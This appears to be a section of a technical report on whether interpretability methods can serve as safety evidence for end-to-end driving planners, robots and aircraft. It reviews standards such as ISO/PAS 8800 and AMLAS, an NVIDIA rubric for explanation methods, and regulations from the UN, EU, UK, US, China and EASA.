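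Giving the checker its own sensor helps, but usually less than it would if the two sensors' misses were independent. Cao and colleagues compared single-sensor detectors and found that the camera detector missed 57.9% of the labelled pedestrians and the lidar detector missed 50.8%. (Many were far away or partly hidden.) If the misses had been independent, the two detectors would have missed the same pedestrian 29.4% of the time. They actually did so 37.1% of the time, since a pedestrian who is hard to detect with one sensor is often hard to detect with the other. A safety case that multiplies the two failure rates will therefore overstate the protection.

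A monitor also helps only if it is switched on. In the Tempe crash, no second system could brake for the pedestrian, because Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was driving. Monitors that read a policy's internal features, such as MIND, are useful in other ways, but they are not independent, because they depend on the activations of the network they check.

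### Interpretability as a supplement

Interpretability can suggest objections to a safety case that nobody has thought of, which is a better reason to include it than winning people's trust. Atakishiyev and colleagues argue that end-to-end driving needs explanations because people will not trust cars whose decisions they can't understand, particularly after accidents. But a convincing explanation can also increase trust in an unsafe car.

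One objection in the small safety case above was that the planner might react to the zebra crossing and not to the person. Behavioural tests can settle this, but only if somebody thinks of testing with pedestrians away from crossings. Explanations of the network can suggest such tests. For example, Motzkus and Bernhard found a link in GTRS between the car in front and the traffic-light grade, and a tester who knows of it can simulate red lights on empty streets. The explanation doesn't have to be complete or even certain to be useful here, because the test will show whether it is right, and a wrong one wastes only some computing time.

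If engineers search a planner's features and find no dangerous shortcut, that is weak evidence that the planner is safe. A shortcut may still exist in the part of the activations that their sparse autoencoder failed to reproduce, or it may appear only in scenes they didn't examine. Lee and colleagues list mechanistic evidence among the kinds a safety case can contain, but they also hold that nobody can yet interpret large networks in causal terms. Arguments that rely on understanding each component therefore can't be fully applied to these networks, in their view.

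Koopman's objections to the robotaxi companies concern mileage, updates and changing environments. A company that could explain every feature in its network would still have to answer all three. He also thinks the industry's usual goal, the absence of unreasonable risk, is too modest because it only means that a car isn't dangerous enough to recall.

Waymo describes its release process in terms of vehicle architecture, driving behaviour and operations, and does not list explanations of the network among its methods. NVIDIA, by contrast, presents its model's stated reasons as a safety feature. Chen and colleagues, who include an engineer from Wayve, a company that develops end-to-end driving, write that hazards in AI systems often have indirect and multiple causes, which makes it harder to identify every risk. That is a reason to look inside the network, although they propose a more systematic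 way of dividing up the safety case.

Interpretability might be most useful just after an update, when the new release has no test mileage of its own. If engineers already know that one release relied on the car in front to judge traffic lights, they can check the next release for the same shortcut before it carries passengers. They would first have to find the feature again, because retraining can move it to a different direction in the activations.

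## What kind of explanation counts as safety evidence

Any form of explanation can help engineers find a fault. In a safety case, an explanation must also support a specific claim, and many of the claims a manufacturer must make come from technical standards.

### What the standards require

ISO 26262 covers faults in a vehicle's electronics, such as a broken sensor or a programming error in the brake controller. ISO 21448 covers systems that are dangerous even though they work as designed. Suppose low sun shines into a camera and the network misses a pedestrian, although no part is broken. In the standard's terms, the low sun is a "triggering condition" and the network's weakness in glare is a "functional insufficiency".

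ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI in production vehicles. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which needs less formal agreement than a full International Standard, and ISO has listed it for revision since February 2026.

A company that claims to conform to ISO/PAS 8800 must meet the requirements worded with "shall". Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates many of them and applies them to a road-sign detector. For example, the company must analyse its datasets for gaps and their root causes, and its tests must give confidence that the system has no unintended functionality. Hawkins lists no requirement to explain how the network works. The detector in the example must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of frames, and the evidence consists of checked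 datasets, a log of design decisions and tests under conditions such as simulated haze.

Annex D of ISO/PAS 8800 treats explainability as a safety-related property, and Annex G of ISO's August 2024 draft has entries headed "Attention or saliency maps" and "Interpretable latent features". All eight annexes are informative, so a company can ignore their advice and still conform. A company can also make explainability binding on itself by writing it into its requirements. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 recommends safety properties as one input when a company derives these requirements. If a company requires that investigators be able to find out which object made the planner brake, it has to show that they can.

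Among the binding requirements, interpretability seems most useful for the one about unintended functionality. For instance, it took a study of GTRS's features to discover that the planner judged traffic lights by the car in front, which nobody had intended.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists topics that a safety case must cover. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it contains no pass/fail criteria, sets no acceptable level of risk and prescribes no technology. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, is used to build the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) divide the work into six stages, from defining the component's scope to deploying it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a pedestrian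 emergency-braking system and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. AMLAS is guidance, so the steps it marks with "shall" are required only for people who choose to follow it.

None of these documents is a law, so companies adopt them voluntarily unless a regulation or contract makes them compulsory. Like other ISO drafts, the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 had a notice on its cover telling reviewers that national regulations might one day refer to it.

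*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a vehicle that contains a language model, with delayed steering as the hazard. It concludes that the solutions in the ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 standards are incomplete for such vehicles.

### Who needs the explanation, and when

A company that promises explanations needs a way to show that they are good enough. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a reusable argument for doing so. Its main claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. Three claims support it: the company uses the right method, provides the explanation in the right context, and presents it in the right format.

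The context consists of a time, a setting and an audience. A doctor may need an explanation with every diagnosis, while a self-driving car may need to provide one only after an incident. Developers mostly need to understand the model as a whole, and users need to understand single decisions. Ward and Habli link these needs to the stages of development:

| Stage | What to explain | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
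| Data management | Whole model or single outputs | Find weaknesses in the data |
| Model learning | Whole model | Help with the design |
| Verification | Whole model or single outputs | Find weaknesses in the model |
| Deployment | Single outputs | Understand decisions |

The claim about the method is that the explanation is of the right type and faithful enough for its purpose. The evidence should therefore cover whether the explanation satisfies its audience, matches what the model computed, and is relevant. Ward and Habli warn that satisfaction alone is not enough. They also note that post-hoc explanations with high measured fidelity can mislead, because quite different explanations may fit the model equally well and small changes to the input may alter them. They set no minimum level of faithfulness, so each company has to choose and defend its own.

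An investigator who wants to know why a planner braked late needs an explanation that is faithful to how the planner made its decision and in a format the investigator can read. A radar heat map made for developers could be faithful but unreadable to the investigator. A clear sentence from the model could misstate why it braked late.

Ward and Habli's worked example is a system that diagnoses eye disease. One network turns a retinal scan into a map of the tissues, and a second network makes a diagnosis from the map. Neither network is interpretable, but doctors reason in the same two steps, so they can follow the system's logic and check the map. Ward and Habli call this explanation faithful by definition because it is the system's own structure.

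That holds because the diagnosis depends on the map, so it would not hold for a planner that outputs an occupancy map but can steer using other activations. Even in the eye system, the structure explains only how the networks are connected, not why the first one labelled a patch of tissue as diseased.

The pattern supports a claim about interpretability, which is only one part of a case for safety. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) similarly concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety argument but cannot assure safety by themselves.

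### The NVIDIA rubric

Ward and Habli leave the choice of method to the company. In *Output Type Before Quality* (Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues, 2026), four NVIDIA employees tried to derive the choice from the standards. They used AMLAS, ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 to write 19 criteria for explanations, spread over seven stages: hazard identification, safety requirements, data management, model development, verification, runtime monitoring and incident investigation.

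They then scored six kinds of method. The first two, SHAP and Grad-CAM, produce attributions. A counterfactual explanation is a changed input that would have led to a different output. A structural causal model is a graph with arrows from causes to effects and equations for how strong the effects are. Causal tracing follows causes to their effects. The last kind is the written reason that a driving VLA produces along with its path.

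A method gets 2 points if its type of output satisfies a criterion, 1 if it partly does and 0 if it cannot. The score does not depend on the quality of the output.

| Method | Satisfied | Partly | Failed | Points out of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model | 16 | 3 | 0 | 35 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 | 25 |
| Counterfactual explanation | 5 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| Written reason | 3 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
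| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 3 | 14 | 7 |

For each stage, Priyadershi and colleagues compare the best causal method (a structural causal model or causal tracing) with the best of the other four:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{best causal score} - \text{best non-causal score}}{2 \times \text{number of criteria}}$$

If Δ is at least 30%, they conclude that the stage requires a causal method.

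Hazard identification has four criteria: a directed chain from an input condition to the hazardous behaviour, the size of the effect, control for confounding, and a list of triggering conditions. The structural causal model satisfies all four, scoring 8 out of 8. The best non-causal method, the counterfactual explanation, scores 3, so the gap is (8 − 3)/8, or 62.5%. The gap is 50% for incident investigation and for data management. For the other four stages it is zero or negative, meaning a non-causal method scores at least as high. SHAP, for example, is acceptable for safety requirements and verification.

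### Why a ranked list is not a chain

ISO/PAS 8800 describes how a triggering condition activates a fault or weakness, which causes an error that can spread through the AI system. In the low-sun example, glare lowers the detector's confidence, the detector fails to report the pedestrian, and the planner does not brake.

Suppose a vehicle brakes late, and an attribution method gives glare a score of 0.5 and low detector confidence a score of 0.3. Glare might delay braking only by lowering the detector's confidence, or the two might be separate causes. The scores fit both explanations equally well. A better detector would solve the problem in the first case, but in the second, glare would still delay braking. More accurate scores would not show which repair is needed, because attribution scores don't show how one factor affects another.

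A list can also rank a factor that has no effect. Suppose a planner brakes late in 30% of night scenes and 10% of day scenes, whether or not it is raining. If 80% of the rainy recordings but only 20% of the dry ones were made at night, the planner brakes late in 26% of rainy scenes and 14% of dry ones. Rain then predicts late braking, even though adding rain to a dry scene would not change how often the planner brakes late.

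This is the difference between the first two levels of a hierarchy by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The first level, association, covers what tends to occur together. The second, intervention, covers what happens if someone changes one thing, written *do*(*X* = *x*). The third covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Priyadershi and colleagues place SHAP, Grad-CAM and written reasons on the first level. They argue that two of their criteria, the size of an effect and the distinction between a root cause and a symptom, belong to the second.

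### The trial on 1,996 clips

To check the rubric, Priyadershi and colleagues tested three of the methods on an NVIDIA driving VLA. They disturbed the images in 1,996 recorded clips with brightness, darkness, random noise, fog, rain, motion blur and a blocked sensor, each at several strengths, which gave 79,840 cases. They measured how far each disturbance shifted the planned path and repeated the analysis on ten random splits of the clips.

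Each method produced the predicted type of output. SHAP produced a ranking, the causal model a graph, and the VLA a written reason. The paper calls this a sanity check because the predictions came from descriptions of the methods.

At the strictest statistical threshold, the graph contained a path to the planned route from only three of the seven disturbances (brightness, darkness and noise). A path from fog appeared at a looser threshold, but the other three disturbances never had one. A simple comparison of disturbed and undisturbed clips showed that all seven had an effect. Priyadershi and colleagues attribute the missing paths to a statistical test that performs poorly with small effects and sparse data. An engineer who trusted the graph would have wrongly concluded that rain and a blocked sensor do not affect the planned route.

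The researchers also tried to identify the cause of a deviation from the signals that follow it, as an investigator would have to. They were right in 30.4% of cases, slightly less than the 30.8% they would have achieved by always naming the most common cause. They call identifying causes this way the central open challenge.

In one case, the car was slowly approaching a stop signal when extra brightness shifted the planned path by 32 metres. SHAP ranked brightness eighth. The causal model's data included the brightness setting, but its search for the anomaly pointed to a later symptom. The written reason did not change, but this was guaranteed because the case came from a group selected for unchanged reasons. Among the quarter of disturbed cases with the largest deviations, some part of the written reason changed in 48.4%, so an alarm based on such changes would miss more than half of these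 cases.

SHAP ranked the actual disturbance among its top five in 52.9% of the silent failures, in which the path moved by more than a metre but the reason stayed the same. However, its scores came from a separate model that predicted the deviations and explained only about 12% of their variance. Priyadershi and colleagues accept that a ranking can help screen for possible triggers, as long as nobody presents it as the main causal evidence.

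### Objections to the rubric

The rubric depends on reading "cause" in Pearl's sense, a choice that Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge. Safety engineers usually mean something looser, a well-reasoned account of how one event led to another. The NTSB produced such an account of the Tempe crash from the software's logs and rules, without a structural causal model. On the looser reading, an engineer could build such an account from logs, tests and several kinds of explanation, and no single method would have to supply all of it.

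The derivation is also open to question for hazard identification. Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800, and AMLAS starts from the results of such an analysis. The chain criterion is based on clauses about analyzing AI errors, so requiring a chain may be sound but belong to a later stage. ISO 21448 does cover triggering conditions, but the rubric cites it for only two of the four criteria, the size of the effect and the list of triggering conditions.

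Priyadershi and colleagues did the scoring themselves and plan to have outside raters check it. They show that changing any one score by a single step would not change any of the three verdicts. But two such changes would overturn the verdict for data management, where the structural causal model has 6 points and the best alternative has 3. Lowering a score for the model and raising one for the alternative, by one step each, would reduce the gap from 50% to 17%. The researchers say that two of the three criteria at this stage are interpretations of the clauses.

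The ranking may place attribution methods too low. OccAM intervenes on the detector's input by deleting lidar points, then runs the detector again. Its heat map doesn't show causal arrows, but its scores reflect more than correlation. Priyadershi and colleagues call the comparison that detected all seven disturbances correlational, but they applied the disturbances themselves to the same clips, so it was an experiment. It measured the effects of the disturbances better than the graph did.

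The rubric's most serious limitation is that it scores the form of an output, not its truth. A graph with every arrow reversed would still score 8 out of 8 for hazard identification. Priyadershi and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable form is necessary but not sufficient. A safety assessor can use the rubric to reject an explanation that cannot support a claim, but needs other tests before accepting one that could.

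### Where SAE features and steering would fall

The rubric does not cover sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, steering or activation patching. It does include causal tracing, but this appears to be a different method from patching, because it fails the effect-size criterion, which patching can meet. The scores below are an inference from the rubric's rule for hazard identification, not a result from Priyadershi and colleagues.

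| Criterion | Named SAE features alone | Features with steering or patching |
|---|---|---|
| Directed chain | Fails | Partly |
| Size of the effect | Fails | Satisfied |
| Control for confounding | Fails | Satisfied |
| List of triggering conditions | Partly | Partly |
| Points out of 8 | 1 | 6 |

A list of active features has the same weakness as a list of important inputs. Its one advantage is that the scenes where a feature is most active may suggest triggering conditions.

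Steering and patching are interventions, so a researcher can run the same scene twice, change one feature in the second run and measure the difference in braking. The weather and time of day cannot confound the result because they are the same in both runs. This tests only the middle of the chain, from the feature to the braking. The researcher also has to show that low sun changes the feature, and that the change in braking leads to a collision in a closed-loop simulation. With both results, the method might also satisfy the chain criterion. The list of triggering conditions would still be incomplete, because it can include only conditions that somebody thought to test or that appear in the data.

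Another rater could reasonably give fewer points for confounding, because changing one feature may also change others whose vectors point in a similar direction, as with the speed and road-user vectors in motion forecasting. A wrongly named feature would also get the same 6 points as a correctly named one.

In Lee and colleagues' terms, steering results would be mechanistic evidence for a causal or explanatory argument. SAE features would probably fall under "Interpretable latent features" in ISO/PAS 8800, a category that is only advisory. A company could still use them as evidence for the binding requirement on unintended functionality. For example, the company could support a claim that its planner does not use the car in front as a cue for traffic lights by setting the "car ahead" features to their average in several hundred simulated scenes and reporting how much the traffic-light grade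 changes. It should report the same for random features, and then remove the car from the images, which tests the claim without relying on the features' names.

For runtime monitoring, methods are scored on whether they give a signal fast enough to use while driving, detect anomalies, and provide a continuously updated indicator of safety. Structural causal models and written reasons tie for the highest score, at 4 out of 6. A monitor like MIND, which reads named features while a robot works, could plausibly match that because it updates a failure score throughout the task. However, it would earn no points under the rubric for warning of a failure, such as a dropped glass, before it happens.

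## What regulators accept for cars, robots and aircraft

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but laws are binding. The law determines what a manufacturer must submit, who judges it, and what the manufacturer must record and report once the product is in use. The main rules for driverless cars do not appear to require an explanation of how a network works internally. European machinery law includes a narrow duty to explain a machine's actions to its operators, and European guidance for aircraft sets detailed objectives for explanations.

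### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, a forum hosted by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted the first global rules for vehicles that drive themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts with much the same technical content but different legal effects, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains.

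UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which the EU, Japan and South Korea apply. The regulation binds the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada. The GTR is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law.

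Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task under stated conditions, even if a driver has to take over when those conditions end. Systems that need constant supervision count as driver assistance and have separate rules, so a carmaker that sells an end-to-end planner as driver assistance has to meet those rules instead.

Regulation No. 185 cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries of it on 30 July 2026, and it becomes law unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months. Until it takes effect, no manufacturer can hold an approval under it. UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, had expected the new rules to enter into force within about a month.

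According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the draft GTR requires the manufacturer to run a safety management system, which is a set of company procedures for finding and controlling hazards throughout the vehicle's life, with regular internal and external audits. The manufacturer must also define where and when the car can drive itself, including road types, speed limits, weather and lighting. It must write a safety case and support it with simulations, track tests and drives on real roads.

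The draft contains general requirements, such as that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system), but no numerical limits. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group said that the texts rely less on fixed pass/fail tests than on the management system, the safety case and monitoring after release. In the example of the pedestrian behind the parked van, no rule sets the distance at which the car must be able to stop. The manufacturer proposes a distance in its safety case, and the assessor decides whether the claim and its evidence are good enough.

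The assessor is a national approval authority under Regulation No. 185 but varies by country under the GTR. Draft guidance, which creates no new obligations, describes how assessors can run their own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues vehicle rules, assessors may use simulation and may choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the stated driving conditions.

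One proposal for the guidance lists criteria for judging whether the manufacturer has tested enough kinds of situation: the driving environment, the car's abilities, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic rules. None of these refers to the network itself.

After release, manufacturers must monitor their cars, investigate safety-related events and report them to the authorities. The European Commission wants to add indicators that give a warning before anyone is hurt. In a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An authority could track this distance without access to the network. If a new release started following other cars more closely, the indicator would show the change but not its cause.

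### Whether the UN rules require an explanation

Sidley's account of the draft GTR mentions no duty to explain how a network reaches its outputs. Neither does the list of contents in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), in which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, sought views on the draft. The draft contained a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, and UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2025) lists a paper that clarifies it.

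The nearest thing to a required explanation is in guidance proposed by the standards body SAE International, under which the manufacturer must analyse and explain the root cause of each collision during testing. If the driving system contributed, the manufacturer must also provide evidence that it has dealt with the cause before the car is approved.

Engineers can do much of this from the logs when the software is modular, as it was in the Tempe crash. With an end-to-end planner, they may have only the sensor data and a planned path in which the car brakes too late. They could then remove the glare from the images and run the planner again to see whether it brakes in time, or use activation patching to find where the information about the pedestrian was lost. The summary of the guidance does not name a method. An authority might also accept a retrained planner that passes the same test, but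 this would not show why the first one failed.

Japan raised this problem in October 2026, in a paper on how to regulate end-to-end systems. The paper lists three concerns: it is hard to see fully how such systems decide, to reproduce their behaviour, and to find the root causes of an accident. The concern about reproducing behaviour applies to planners that generate paths from random noise, unless the manufacturer has stored the noise.

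Japan proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then change the text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2028, and final proposals by January 2029. Before 2028, therefore, Regulation No. 185 is unlikely to include a specific duty to explain end-to-end planners.

### What approval authorities know about AI

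Even if a manufacturer submitted a study of its planner's features, an approval authority might not know how to judge it. In March 2025, Britain and Germany warned WP.29 that authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI, as UNECE's *AI* (2025) records. WP.29 set up a working group on the subject. A year later, Sweden's representative said authorities would eventually need clear instructions for assessing AI.

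By April 2026, the group had drafted a catalogue of 23 risks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The risks include "blackbox behaviour", poisoned training data and too few tests. For each risk, the catalogue lists standards that might help, including ISO/PAS 8800. The group has not finished its reference document for manufacturers and authorities, and it asked for time until June 2027 in UNECE's *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026).

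Some participants doubt that AI needs special rules. *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), by the car suppliers' association CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA, argued that existing vehicle regulations still worked for machine learning as manufacturers then used it. France had argued that trust in AI depends on transparency, according to UNECE's *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

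In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed regulating AI through a company's internal processes. An "AI management system" would cover data, model development, testing and changes. The Dutch paper presents it as a way to avoid special tests for AI products and new approvals for updated models. A draft text on AI in vehicle safety systems is stricter about updates. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a retrained network counts as a new version of the system under the draft and needs new validation and assessment.

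The stricter approach is safer for networks that nobody can fully explain. A company can follow a good process and still release a planner that has learned to infer the state of a traffic light from the car in front. If updates needed no new approval, outside assessors would have no occasion to check for that fault before the new version reached the road. However, the stricter approach delays updates, including those that repair faults.

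### The EU and the UK

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) set the EU's own rules for driverless vehicles. A manufacturer submits a description of the system and its safety concept, evidence of its safety management, and test results. National approval authorities, or the test organisations that work for them (technical services), assess these against detailed specifications. According to the European Union, an amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking, in which the car parks itself with no one inside.

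The documents have to explain what the system does and how the manufacturer keeps it safe. An engineer can usually write this explanation from the design. For an end-to-end planner, it could cover the sensors, the conditions in which the vehicle can drive itself and the fallback, without explaining how the network chooses a path. Manufacturers must also report on safety once vehicles are in service. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system soon after adoption.

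Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in 2024, and the government planned to have it fully in operation in the second half of 2027. The transport secretary authorises vehicles that can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring them. For each one, a company must accept responsibility for how the vehicle drives. The government must also publish a statement of safety principles that aims for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

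The Act makes it a crime for the responsible company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and it provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame. It does not require anyone to explain how a network works internally, though the principles or later regulations could. Without such a requirement, a company could truthfully tell an inspector that it does not know why its planner braked late.

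### The United States and China

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the existing federal standards, which cover parts such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can order a recall if it later finds a defect. A car without a steering wheel or pedals may need an exemption from some standards. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) asks for comments on how the agency handles such exemptions.

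Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the GTR into its regulations. Federal law requires vehicle safety standards to be specific and objective, so a general duty to explain a network adequately would be hard to turn into one. A measurable duty would fit better, such as requiring a recorder to store enough data for the manufacturer to reproduce the planned path to within 10 centimetres.

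NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving and plans to accept comments until July 2027. The topics of the proposed chapters include safety cases, testing, data recording and crash behaviour. None of the chapter titles refers to explaining a network.

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes involving their automated driving systems. Under the June 2025 version, they have five days to report the most serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies or an airbag inflates. The reports describe the crash and the vehicle, and NHTSA can ask for more information if it opens an investigation.

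States decide who may operate self-driving cars on their roads, and California judges the cars by how they behave. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles for testing and for public use, and a separate permit from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

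China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. According to UNECE's *ADS* (2026), China's representative told a meeting on the draft GTR that the corresponding national regulation was based on the draft but had more detailed provisions.

For example, if a driver does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside, or at least in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. It must switch on its hazard lights, and the system may not start again until someone restarts the vehicle. An assessor can check all of this on a track. The published summary includes no requirement to explain how the network works.

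### Robots

In the EU, robots come under the Machinery Directive until 20 January 2027, when the new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces it. For most machines, the manufacturer assesses its own product, keeps a technical file and attaches the CE mark, and authorities can check the file later. The new regulation requires an outside body to assess certain safety functions that use machine learning and have "self-evolving" behaviour.

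This requirement covers a network only if it performs a safety function. Suppose π0.5 chooses an arm's movements while a separate controller limits speed and force. π0.5 can make mistakes, but it does not perform a safety function, so it is not covered. If the manufacturer replaces the laser scanner that detects people near the arm with a network that detects them in camera images, that network does perform a safety function. The manufacturer might still argue that the network is not self-evolving because its weights no longer change after training.

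For autonomous machines whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe the system's capabilities and limits where appropriate, along with the data and the development and testing methods. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features or activation patching could provide evidence for this description, but a manufacturer can also write it from test results alone.

The regulation's duty to explain is in its section on ergonomics, which requires a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, "such as what it is going to do and why". A robot with a vision-language model could easily produce such an explanation, but the regulation includes no test of whether the explanation is faithful to how the model chose the action.

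A policy like DeepThinkVLA, whose statements about its grasp had little effect on its movements, could mislead an operator by giving a clear reason that played no part in what the robot did.

ISO 10218:2025, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on complete installations. It specifies safety functions, such as emergency stops and speed limits, and how reliable they must be. Engineers can test these functions without knowing what the robot's learned policy represents, so factories can use learned policies with little or no interpretability.

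Humanoids make this separation harder. An arm bolted to the floor usually stops safely when a controller cuts its power, but a humanoid falls over, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. An ISO group has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. If a neural network keeps the robot balanced, it has to work correctly during an emergency stop, which makes it part of a safety function. The manufacturer can then no longer leave it out of the safety argument.

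### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) approves aircraft designs before they enter service. For conventional aviation software, engineers trace each piece of code to a written requirement and test it. This does not work for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement such as detecting a runway from 3 kilometres away. EASA therefore published separate guidance on machine learning, most recently in a March 2024 concept paper.

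The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more independent automation for later. It defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable information about how an application produces its results. It sets different objectives for two groups. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need explanations during development and after flights, while pilots and air traffic controllers need them during operation.

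For the first group, the applicant must identify who needs an explanation and why, then choose and document methods that meet those needs. The system should also indicate how confident it is and detect inputs outside the conditions it was designed for. For pilots and controllers, explanations must be clear, relevant, timely and suitably detailed.

Suppose a network finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot where to steer. An engineer needs to know whether it relies on the runway's edges or on a road that runs beside many of the runways in the training data. The engineer could test this by editing the road out of the images and measuring how far the predicted position moves. The pilot has no time to read about image features in the last seconds before landing, so a warning that the network's estimate is unreliable would be more useful. The pilot can respond to it by breaking off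 the landing.

EASA's objectives go further than the rules for cars because applicants have to decide what explanation each group needs and show that they have provided it. The objectives do not require mechanistic interpretability. An applicant could use heat maps or tests with changed inputs if these meet the stated need. The objectives are guidance, not law. In November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal to turn its work on AI into detailed specifications and accepted ways of complying with them.

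Aviation also has a long-established reporting system. EU rules generally give organisations 72 hours after learning of a serious safety event to report it to the authorities. The reports include events in which nobody was hurt, so EASA could find out before an accident that a network repeatedly misplaces a runway.

### Where the EU AI Act applies

The EU AI Act treats cars and aircraft differently from machinery. Its requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products approved under the main EU laws on vehicles and aviation. Instead, the Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new rules under the vehicle and aviation laws. EASA's proposal is part of this process for aviation.

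In the 2024 version of the Act, the requirements applied directly to AI that serves as a safety component in machinery and needs an outside assessment. They included technical documentation, automatic logs and enough transparency for the organisation using the system to interpret its output. The requirements were due to take effect on 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 in its Digital Omnibus on AI.

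According to a headline on the page for ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the Digital Omnibus is now in force. Robot manufacturers therefore have to use the amended text of the AI Act to determine when its requirements take effect and how far they still apply directly to machinery.

The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A pedestrian injured by a driverless car cannot use this right to demand an explanation of why the car did not brake.

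### What the records would allow an investigator to explain

An investigator can explain an accident only as far as the available records allow. The requirements for these records differ a good deal. The GTR entry below comes from a May 2026 amendment that UNECE lists.

| Rules | Data to be kept |
|---|---|
| GTR No. 26 | Camera images from 7 seconds before to 7 seconds after an event, along with other driving data |
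| California law | The automated system's sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, kept for three years |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, kept for one year |
| EASA guidance | Data needed to explain the system's behaviour after a flight |

Seven seconds of images would have covered the whole Tempe crash sequence and helped an investigator judge whether a human driver could have avoided the crash. To explain an end-to-end planner's behavior, the investigator also has to rerun the same version of the network on the same inputs and confirm that it produces the same path before changing anything to find the cause.

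Camera images alone would often not be enough for this. BEVFusion, for example, detected nothing without lidar data. California's requirement comes closer to being enough because it covers sensor data in general. The investigator would also need the network's weights, the car's route and recent movement, and any random noise that the planner used.

Storing the images is part of the difficulty. The cameras that Schwarzkopf and colleagues used capture 72.5 megapixels per frame. At three bytes per pixel and ten frames per second, 14 seconds of uncompressed images take up about 30 gigabytes. Compression reduces this considerably but slightly changes the images, so the planner may produce a slightly different path from them.

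Activations can be much smaller. The planner by Gagvani and colleagues combines its inputs into a vector of 384 numbers. At four bytes per number and ten vectors per second, 14 seconds of data take up about 215 kilobytes. An investigator could use these vectors to check which features were active before the crash, even if the original images were lost. Larger models would need more space, but a manufacturer could store just the layers it has studied.

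None of the requirements in the table mentions activations. The data on safety-related decisions that the Machinery Regulation requires might include them, and an applicant could use them to meet EASA's objective. For cars, a rule to record activations would be easy to follow, but the recordings would help only if someone had already established what the features do.

### Approvals based on interpretability

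No publicly documented approval of a car, robot or aircraft appears to have used SAE features, activation patching or heat maps as evidence. Manufacturers may have submitted such evidence privately, since approval files and full safety cases are usually confidential.

Once Regulation No. 185 is in force, a manufacturer could include such results in its safety case, since it chooses much of its own evidence. The authority would have to decide whether the named features are real, whether the interventions were realistic and whether the results still hold for the version on sale. The UN working group's reference document might help with these questions, but it is not due until June 2027.
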